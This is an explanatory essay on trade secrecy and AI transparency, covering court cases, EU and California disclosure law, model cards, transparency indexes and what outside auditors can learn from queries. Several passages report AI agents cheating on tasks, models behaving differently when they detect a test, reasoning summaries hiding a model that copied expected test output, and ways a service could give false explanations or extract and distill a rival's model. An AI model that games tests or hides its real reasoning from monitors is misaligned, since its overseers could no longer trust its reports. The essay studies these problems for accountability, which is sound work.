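Decision models are particularly easy to keep secret. Cofone and Strandburg point out that competitors can buy most industrial products and take them apart, but a lender uses its formula in private and each applicant sees only her own result. The lender also holds the records of past loans that a competitor would need to develop the formula independently, so its secret may last a long time even if the formula cost very little to develop. A company that sells access to a chatbot is more exposed to reverse engineering because customers see many outputs, so OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT prohibit it.

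Owning a trade secret doesn't by itself entitle a firm to refuse a government's demand for it. Cofone and Strandburg explain that a firm can sue only over misappropriation, which doesn't include disclosure required by law. American firms have instead relied on rules of evidence and the Constitution's protection of property.

### Secret scores in American courts

Most of the American cases depend on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes someone's liberty or property.

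In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because COMPAS's developer kept the scoring method secret.

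The court rejected Loomis's appeal. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it forbade judges to treat such a score as decisive, and it required a written warning that the company doesn't disclose how it weighs the facts. Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

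Checking the inputs is useful, but it isn't enough. If the refused applicant finds that a missed payment on her record belongs to someone else, she still can't tell whether the mistake led to the refusal unless she knows it took 35 points off her score. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, describes the similar case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole after a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on his form but couldn't prove how much it affected his score, because the weights were secret.

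Teachers in Houston had more success. Their school district used EVAAS, a program from the SAS Institute, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers who scored badly. SAS kept the code secret even from the district, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would require rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's scores.

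In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores and let their due process claim go to trial. He didn't order SAS to reveal its code. He said that if the teachers won, the proper remedy would be to stop the district from using the scores this way and leave the trade secrets alone. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify, and SAS could keep its code secret.

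That remedy is harder to apply when prosecutors want to use the software's output as evidence of a crime. In *New Jersey v. Pickett* (2021), they relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample includes a particular person's DNA. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence's experts read the code on a supervised computer and take notes by hand, with a million-dollar liability for any breach of confidence. Reading the program's code, about 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years of full-time work.

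The appeal court ordered the company to give the defence the code and related documents under a protective order, which bars anyone who sees the material from passing it on or using it outside the case. The judges noted that experts had found mistakes in other DNA programs. The ruling doesn't give every defendant automatic access, because the judges also asked lower courts to consider how specific a defendant's request is and how well the court can protect the company's property.

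Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases. Courts in commercial disputes already order firms to show secrets to a competitor's lawyers and experts under protective orders, and a criminal defendant is much less likely than a competitor to use those secrets in a rival business. An expert could still leak the code, but that risk also exists in commercial cases, so it seems a weak reason to give someone facing prison less access than a business gets.

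*Pickett* is a counterexample to premise B3, that showing a model to an overseer amounts to giving it away. But due process restricts governments, not private lenders, so the refused applicant would have to rely on the reasons that American credit law requires lenders to give, or on European law if she lived in Europe.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when an Austrian operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

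Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret entitled it to say no more. It had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had equal weight. In October 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled that this wasn't enough. Vienna's city council was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined because it decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told CK nothing new.

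CK took the council to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should at least disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify all this. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had given her suggested that her credit was very good, yet she had lost a €10 contract because of its assessment.

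The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much explanation the GDPR required. The judges answered that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and understandable form. The explanation had to show which of her data the agency had used, even if the calculation was complex. Its purpose was to let her express her view and contest the decision.

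The judges also held that sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation wouldn't meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data, as a counterfactual explanation does.

If a firm believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The judges held that the GDPR rules this out because it requires the interests to be weighed case by case. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) calls this kind of secrecy "authority-mediated".

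The invented lender could comply by writing: "We used your income of 32,000 and your two missed payments. You scored 550 and needed 580. With one missed payment you would have scored 585." Sending only the formula would not comply, because it would leave out the data used and the pass mark. The false explanation about her address would not comply either. The words "actually applied" therefore legally require a faithful explanation, but not a complete account of the model.

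A faithful letter could still reveal a secret when a model is this simple. Suppose the lender adds that an income of 80,000 would have given her exactly 580. A competitor who saw the letter could then work out the whole formula:

- one missed payment changes the score by 585 − 550 = 35 points
- a thousand of income adds (580 − 550) / (80 − 32) = 0.625 points
- the starting value is 550 − 0.625 × 32 + 35 × 2 = 600.

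The lender could ask the authority to let it omit the second example or the exact scores. The authority might agree, since the applicant would still learn that one missed payment decided the outcome. A lender with hundreds of inputs would have a much weaker case, because the same letter would reveal very little of its model.

The judgment rejects premises B1 and B2 as far as the applicant is concerned, because a firm can explain its decision to her without showing her the code or the weights. But the procedure can be slow, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as this case took. CK had won in the federal court more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

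### Three European rights to an explanation

CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. Under that argument, applicants would have had to seek an explanation from the lender, which could say that it didn't know the logic behind the score.

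The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers more loan decisions because the assessment only has to be partly automated. Article 86 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems more generally, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Based solely on automated processing, with serious effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Based on a high-risk system's output, with serious effects that the person considers harmful |
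| Who must explain | The firm responsible for the processing, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The firm that uses the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Related rights | Human intervention, and a chance to respond and contest | A chance to respond, and a review of the assessment and decision | None in the same article |
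| Start date | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

If the invented lender's staff look at each score and then decide for themselves, the GDPR's right might not apply, because the decision isn't solely automated. But the score is still part of the assessment, so the directive's right would apply.

Article 86's start date is less certain. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 before then, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are in the same postponed chapter as those duties. Someone could still argue that it already applies, because Article 86 itself is in a different chapter and the Act's general start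 date was 2 August 2026. Even after December 2027, it will add little for borrowers, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, and separately Górski, argued in 2026 that an explanation can comply with the law and still be empty. There is some evidence that many explanations are. Cofone and Strandburg cite a 2024 study by Alexander Wulf and Ognyan Seizov, who found that the disclosures firms make under the GDPR are often vague, incomplete or impossible to act on.

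The lender might write, "Our system considered your income and payment history, and a better payment history would have raised your score." This is concise, intelligible and true, but hardly more useful to her than the basic description that Wallace and Castro proposed. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an authority should probably reject it, since "payment history" barely identifies the data. Stricter enforcement could solve that part of the problem.

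It wouldn't help with the more basic problem that even an accurate explanation can't show whether a decision was right. Judging that requires error rates and test results, which a right to have one decision explained doesn't clearly provide.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, rather than explain decisions to the people they affect. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law lists 12 topics for the summary, including where the data came from, how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. Developers don't have to disclose code, weights or a list of individual works.

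xAI, which also challenged Colorado's AI Act, sued to block the law. It argues that the summary would reveal trade secrets, which the Fifth Amendment protects as property that the government can't take without compensation. It also argues that the law is too vague and forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.

The property argument has some legal basis, since the Supreme Court recognised in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But xAI has to show that a summary would reveal a trade secret. Hattingh gives the example of a developer with a new method of filtering data, who could disclose that the data is filtered without describing the method. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published general summaries. If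 California accepts those, xAI will find it hard to explain why its own would be more damaging. xAI argues, however, that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". MLex (2026) quotes a less dismissive passage on the First Amendment, in which he found a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the March ruling stands and the duty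 remains in force.

xAI fears that the summaries will reveal too much, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, thinks they reveal too little. OpenAI's summary, for example, lists broad sources such as public websites and licensed data, but copyright holders can't tell from it whether OpenAI used their work. Orr argues that even a longer list wouldn't explain why a company chose its data. Both complaints are possible because the law requires a "high-level summary" without defining the term. For a summary as general as OpenAI's, Orr's complaint seems better founded.

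Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about catastrophic risks. Sokhansanj notes that developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish. This makes a constitutional challenge less likely to succeed, but it lets developers make the first decision about what counts as secret, whereas the Court of Justice gave that decision to an authority or a court.

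### How much secrecy is justified

Cofone and Strandburg argue that firms can justify much less secrecy than they claim. They treat those who make important decisions about people as partly agents of the public, but agents who also have their own interests. A lender might keep its formula secret to protect an investment or to hide careless work, and outsiders can't tell which.

They accept that secrecy can encourage innovation by stopping competitors from copying work they didn't pay for. But they think this reason for secrecy often doesn't apply. When a city commissions a scoring tool, the contract can cover its development cost. A private firm may recover its costs through patents, copyright or a head start over its rivals. Secrecy can also create the lemons problem described earlier.

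Cofone and Strandburg would divide disclosure by stage as well as by audience. They think every firm should start by publishing its error rates and group outcomes. Suppose a lender refuses 30 per cent of the people who would have repaid but approves only 10 per cent of those who would default. It may have a good reason, or it may be avoiding its own losses at the expense of good applicants. Cofone and Strandburg would presume there was a problem and make the lender justify the pattern. If it couldn't, it would have to disclose more, either publicly or to an auditor, agency or court that keeps the details confidential.

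A very inaccurate model would get almost no protection, since its owner has little worth copying. They acknowledge that models of middling accuracy are harder cases, that keeping such a model secret is sometimes best for society, and that auditors and agencies may lack the necessary expertise.

Error rates are a less reliable trigger in lending than this suggests. The lender never learns how many of the people it refused would have repaid, so the 30 per cent in the example could only be an estimate. Cofone and Strandburg would accept estimates and treat a lender's failure to produce one as a warning sign. That seems fair if the lender hasn't tried, but two honest lenders could make different assumptions and reach very different figures.

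The best reply to their argument is that firms invest before they know what an authority will make them disclose. If disclosure depends on a later judgement about error rates and the public interest, a developer can't be sure that its secret is safe, and publication can't be undone. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, make a related objection to proposals to remove trade-secret protection in areas of significant public interest. They expect such exceptions to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective, and prefer to involve third parties who act in the public interest.

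This is a good argument against an open-ended power to order publication. It is much weaker against requiring firms to give applicants reasons or show code to an expert under a protective order, because a firm can usually do both and keep its secret. Lawmakers can also reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance what each audience will receive, so that a lender can plan for the rules before it builds a model. xAI didn't have that chance with the models it had released before California passed AB 2013.

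## What documents and queries reveal about a closed model

European law lets a firm explain a decision to an applicant without showing her the code or the weights. Regulators, customers and researchers ask broader questions, such as whether a model discriminates or how often it fails. Most of them have only the documents a firm publishes and the answers its model gives. If premise B2 of the secrecy claim were true, and only the code or the weights could show how a model computes its outputs, they would have little evidence to work with.

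### What code and weights show

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often unnecessary for showing that a decision process is fair, because computer scientists have other ways to check a program, including some that keep the code secret. It adds that disclosure is often insufficient, because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading its code. With machine learning, the code reveals the learning method but not the rule that the method extracted from the data.

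The invented lender's program might come down to one line:

score = a + b × income + c × missed payments

Thousands of lenders could use the same line of code. An applicant can't tell whether a missed payment lowers her score by 35 points or 350 unless she knows that c is −35. If the lender used a neural network, the code would show the number of layers but almost nothing about how the network calculates her score.

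Publishing a, b and c would settle the matter for this lender, but publishing the weights of a network that has billions of them wouldn't. Nobody can read that many numbers, and even the best of the tools that Zhong and colleagues tested helped an investigator only modestly. But anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, send it as many test cases as they like and know that the same version answers each time. For a large model, this is probably more useful to an outsider than inspecting the weights.

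Kroll's group raises a further problem. Someone who has read the published rule can still wonder whether the firm used it in her case.

Public code can also go unexamined. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL security software on which hundreds of thousands of web servers relied. Anyone could read the code, and thousands of skilled programmers worked with it, yet nobody reported the flaw for two and a half years. Ananny and Crawford argue more generally in *Seeing without knowing* that seeing a system is not the same as knowing how it works or being able to govern it. Still, secrecy wouldn't have made Heartbleed harmless, and publishing code gives people a chance to find mistakes.

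### Degrees of openness

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to calling AI systems simply open or closed. They divide a system into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application around the model, and the people who build it. A company can open each component to a different degree.

System prompts are standing instructions that a company adds to whatever the user writes. In 2025, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Someone who had studied only the weights wouldn't have seen the new instruction. Nobel and colleagues point out that two products with identical weights can behave very differently because their filters, tools or stored information differ.

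A buyer therefore learns little from the word "open". Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, but not the training data or training code, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a special licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which includes the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code, so full openness is feasible, at least for an organisation that doesn't need to recover its costs.

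In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) disputes the idea that software is inherently mysterious. People can understand a system through its design and goals, or through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Documents can explain the design and goals, and queries can reveal some of the rest.

### Model cards and system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. A card describes the model's intended uses and known limits, the data and methods used to test it, and how the results differ between groups of people. System cards cover a whole product, including its safeguards. Those for leading language models usually also report tests for dangerous abilities.

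A model card can be very useful without revealing anything about how the model works. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a model card with evaluation details. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that online platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers whose makers were reluctant to publish such evidence.

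The error rates matter a great deal when a platform decides what to do with a flagged image. Suppose it scans ten million images, of which 100 are illegal, with a classifier that catches 90 per cent of illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It will flag 90 illegal images and about 10,000 innocent ones. A platform can work this out without access to the model's weights, and one that knows it will have trained staff check each flagged image before it accuses anyone.

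Cards for general-purpose models are harder to use. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards, which with their supporting pages came to roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, or about two hours' reading each. Some concentrate on ability and others on safety. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or amounts of reasoning, so a buyer can't simply compare the scores. One of Ananny and Crawford's ten limits of transparency is that an organisation can bury important facts in a mass of disclosure. A 30,000-word document could have the same effect even if the company doesn't intend it.

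In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) recommend deciding first who will read a disclosure and what decision it should inform. Their example is Anthropic's report on misuse of its models, which the company writes partly so that governments and other developers can stop similar threats. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope consults for it. The organization publishes recommendations on disclosure, but the advice seems sound. The image classifier's card works well because its main readers, the platforms, all face much the same decision.

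The firm also writes its own card and chooses which tests to report. Having an outside evaluator write the report doesn't fully solve this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Scoring what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclosed about their flagship foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. It used 100 indicators, each worth one point, such as whether the company discloses the computing used in the final training run and whether it publishes its default system prompt.

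Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information, with some help from an AI agent. Two team members scored each answer independently and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, then invited the companies to respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Area | Points available | Average score | Share |
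|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, such as data and computing | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model, its tests and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use, policies and monitoring after release | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

The average total was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This makes the test results in system cards less reliable, because a model may do well on questions it has already seen.

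The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025. That drop is too rough a measure of how much companies cut back, because the team had replaced 55 of the indicators, often to make the standard stricter, and left only nine unchanged. Half as many companies also submitted reports. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, which reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, also mentions the change in criteria. A few reversals don't depend on the criteria. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. It is safe to conclude that disclosure was poor in 2025 and that some companies had cut back.

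The scores also measure disclosure, not quality, so a company with a bad model could score 95. A company gets one point for naming its computing provider, the same as for publishing its evaluation of the model's risks.

Releasing weights didn't guarantee a high score. Among companies that release them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The type of customer seems to matter more. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points for disclosing data, computing and other resources as the remaining nine. This fits the argument that explanation helps sell AI, since business customers can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers. However, four companies are very few to generalise from.

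These scores describe models from the first half of 2025. Some companies have since published more. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with an extensive card.

### When outsiders have to guess

When a company doesn't disclose a model's training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it), outsiders estimate it from clues such as the company's spending and chip supply. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

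An error of this kind can have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If outsiders estimate 2 × 10^26 for a model that used 7 × 10^25, they will wrongly place it above that threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that the lower figures also undermine proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters.

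Outsiders can't check Kaplan's correction, as is usual with a company's own statements. Another LessWrong user pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Questioning a chatbot wouldn't settle this, since its answers don't reliably show how many operations went into training it. It also wouldn't reveal the measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which include the share of AI research that AI itself performs and how the company divides its computing power. The public will learn these things only if the company, or someone with access to it, reports them.

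### What queries can establish

Queries reveal a model's behaviour much better than documents do. Suppose an analyst falsely explains the applicant's score by claiming that the lender's model penalises her district. A tester sends the model her file, then sends it again with a different address, and gets 550 both times. The matching scores show that the model didn't do so in her case. A tester who repeats this with thousands of files can look for discrimination without knowing the formula.

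The same approach works for language models. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish its own safety tests, including how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rates were:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
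| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the two Google models differ more from each other than the better one does from OpenAI's. A customer choosing an agent to handle its accounts would learn more from this table than from any of the companies' source code. A single tester ran the same scenarios on every model, which avoids the main problem with comparing system cards. But the rates apply only to those 25 scenarios and to Gray Swan's definition of cheating, so a customer with unusual tasks should run its own tests.

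*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that independent researchers who test AI models lack legal protection and have no shared channel for reporting what they find. Many therefore report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to pay rewards for reported flaws, as software companies often do. They also propose a central body to pass reports on to every affected firm.

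### Rare, changing and test-aware behaviour

A clean set of tests can't prove that a model never misbehaves. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent, so a service that answers a million requests a day could fail on 3,000 of them. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the lender's program had a special rule for one surname, a tester who never tried that surname would not find the rule.

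A model can also change after the test. A company may retrain it, compress it to save money or edit the system prompt, as xAI did with Grok. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers the worse possibility that a service's operator misstates which model is answering. The Transparency Index has indicators for some of this, such as whether a company publishes a change log and discloses how much it has compressed the version customers get. Customers can use an honest company's log to decide when to repeat their tests, but they can't rely on a log to detect dishonesty.

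Some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has seen this in its own testing and acknowledges that it lowers confidence in the results. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and cut pollution until they were over. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn this behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

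For this reason, a high rate of bad behaviour is usually more informative than a low one. If Grok 4.7 cheats in half of its runs, it clearly can and will cheat in similar situations. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 per cent might reflect how it behaves in real use, or partly how it behaves when it treats a task as a test. Treating a task as a test could also raise the rate, if a model takes risks because it treats its surroundings as unreal.

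### How a remote service can lie about a decision

Queries are least reliable for checking the reason behind a single decision. *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares an online service to a nightclub bouncer, who can turn someone away for one reason and give another.

Suppose the lender secretly takes 40 points off applicants from one district. A woman who lives there earns 40,000 and has missed one payment, so her score is

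600 + 25 − 35 − 40 = 550

and the lender refuses her. It tells her that a missed payment costs 75 points. This is a lie, but 600 + 25 − 75 is also 550, so everything she has heard adds up. Le Merrer and Trédan show that the trick works generally. For any single decision, a service can construct a second model that uses only acceptable facts and gives the same result, then explain that model instead of the real one. One answer can't expose the lie, because an honest service could have given exactly the same answer.

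Two answers can sometimes show that the lender is using more than income and missed payments. Suppose the woman's cousin lives in another district and, like her, earns 40,000 and has missed one payment, but he scores 590 and gets the loan. A formula based only on income and missed payments would have given them the same score.

Le Merrer and Trédan found that someone comparing several explanations would have a low chance of catching a false one in practice. A real credit model may use hundreds of inputs, and few applicants match on every acceptable input or show each other their letters. An auditor with query access doesn't need to find a matching applicant, because she can submit the same file twice and change only the address.

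The auditor's test still depends on the lender running her test files through the model it uses for applicants. The lender could recognise the files and score them without the 40-point penalty, or explain two conflicting answers by claiming that it updated the model between them. Queries can therefore expose a firm that lies carelessly or is unlucky, but they can't prove that a firm is telling the truth.

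### What the answers give away

The same access that helps an auditor can help a competitor. A rival could work out the invented lender's whole formula from the three scores in its letter to the applicant, or from three well-chosen queries. In general, working out a weighted sum of n inputs takes n + 1 scores. The lender could protect itself by returning only "approve" or "refuse". A competitor would then have to search for the income at which the decision changes, which is 24,000 with one missed payment and 80,000 with two. By halving the range each time, it could find each figure to the nearest thousand in about eight queries. It could then predict all of the lender's decisions, provided it guessed that the formula was a weighted sum. It still wouldn't know the scores, because a lender that doubled every number and used a cut-off of 1,160 would make the same decisions. But the restriction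 also hurts auditors, who would miss a 40-point penalty whenever it didn't change the decision.

Firms also worry that applicants will use what they learn to cheat. Security experts have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should stay safe even if the enemy steals the system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but warn against relying on it as the main protection. An applicant who learns that a missed payment lowers her score by 35 points can benefit only by paying on time. If she can gain by inventing a higher income, the lender should be checking payslips anyway. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't help against copying, though, because a formula that no applicant can cheat still loses its commercial value when a rival gets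 it.

Large language models are much harder to copy exactly, because nobody can solve for billions of weights the way they can for two. Researchers have recovered small parts of these models. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries to extract the final layer of two small, older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then made such attacks more difficult. A competitor is more likely to use distillation, training its own model on the stronger model's answers. The new model has different weights but reproduces some of the stronger model's abilities.

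On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is a common technique and isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

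Copying a very simple model takes fewer queries than auditing it. Three queries are enough to copy the lender's model, but not to test it for discrimination. The reverse is probably true of a large language model, because copying a broad range of abilities takes a huge number of varied answers, while a safety comparison like Gray Swan's uses 25 scenarios. An AI company can therefore allow outsiders enough queries for serious testing while limiting the volume that would help a rival. Fear of distillation is a decent reason to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, but a poor reason to shut out researchers.

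### Why companies hide a model's reasoning

Fear of copying also affects how much of a model's chain of thought users see. Many providers show only a summary. Nobel and colleagues quote OpenAI's guide for developers: "we don't expose the raw reasoning tokens". When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, its stated reasons for this policy included competitive advantage, user experience and its own ability to monitor the model's thinking.

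The commercial reason is that a rival could use the working to train its own model. With the working for a thousand difficult maths problems, the rival can train its model to imitate each step, which is easier than training it to find a method from the final answers alone. A summary gives a reader the gist but leaves out most of the detail that makes the working good training material.

A summary can also leave out the details that made full reasoning useful to the monitors in OpenAI's experiments. Suppose a model writes, "The test file is visible, so I can copy the expected output." A summary might turn this into "I reviewed the available files and completed the task." The summary would be true, but the user wouldn't know that the model had cheated. She also can't compare the summary with the full reasoning, so she has to trust the model to write down its real reasons and the provider to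 summarise them fairly.

While distillation remains so cheap, companies have a reasonable case for not showing customers all of a model's reasoning. That case is much weaker for an auditor who is bound to confidentiality and wants the records of a few hundred suspicious runs.

### Which questions outsiders can answer

| Question about a closed model | Published documents | Queries |
|---|---|---|
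| How often is it wrong, and for whom? | Yes, if the firm reports errors by group honestly | Partly, on cases where the tester knows the right answer |
| Would changing one fact change the result? | Rarely | Yes, for the version that answers |
| Does it ever do something dangerous? | Only if the firm found it and reported it | They can show that it does, but not that it never will |
| What data and computing went into it? | Yes, if the firm discloses them | Very little |
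| Did the firm test it properly and fix what it found? | Only by the firm's own account | No |
| Did this model make this decision, for the reason given? | No | They can expose some lies, but can't confirm the truth |

Premise B2 fails for the first three questions, since outsiders can learn a lot about how a model behaves without its code or weights. The last three aren't mainly about code either. Someone has to see the lender's logs to find out whether it used its published formula on the day it refused the applicant, and read its emails to find out whether it ignored a warning about the 40-point penalty.

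## Confidential inspection and cryptographic proof

The lender's logs and emails could contain answers that can't be found through queries. Few firms would publish these records, but an inspector bound to confidentiality could read them. For some questions, the lender wouldn't have to show anyone its formula, because cryptography lets it prove facts about numbers it keeps secret.

### What each level of access adds

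*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The table applies them to the lender that secretly takes 40 points off applicants from one district.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it adds in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and answers | Two files that differ only in district get different answers |
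| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an answer | The score behind "approve" or "refuse", which exposes the penalty even when it doesn't change the decision |
| White-box | All the weights, and permission to modify the model | The −40 itself, and any penalty that nobody thought to test for |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, internal test results, documents and staff | Who added the penalty, when and why |

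A language model's weights are harder to read than those of the lender's model, but an auditor can still use them to search for failures. She can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, while a black-box tester has to guess. She can also train the model a little further to test for harmful abilities that the developer thought it had removed, since a small number of examples may bring them back.

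Casper's group gives the example of testing whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. To show that it doesn't, a black-box tester can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. Finding no trace in the model's internal numbers of whether a user was liberal or conservative would be much stronger evidence. But tools for reading a network's internals are still unreliable, as Zhong and colleagues' experiments showed.

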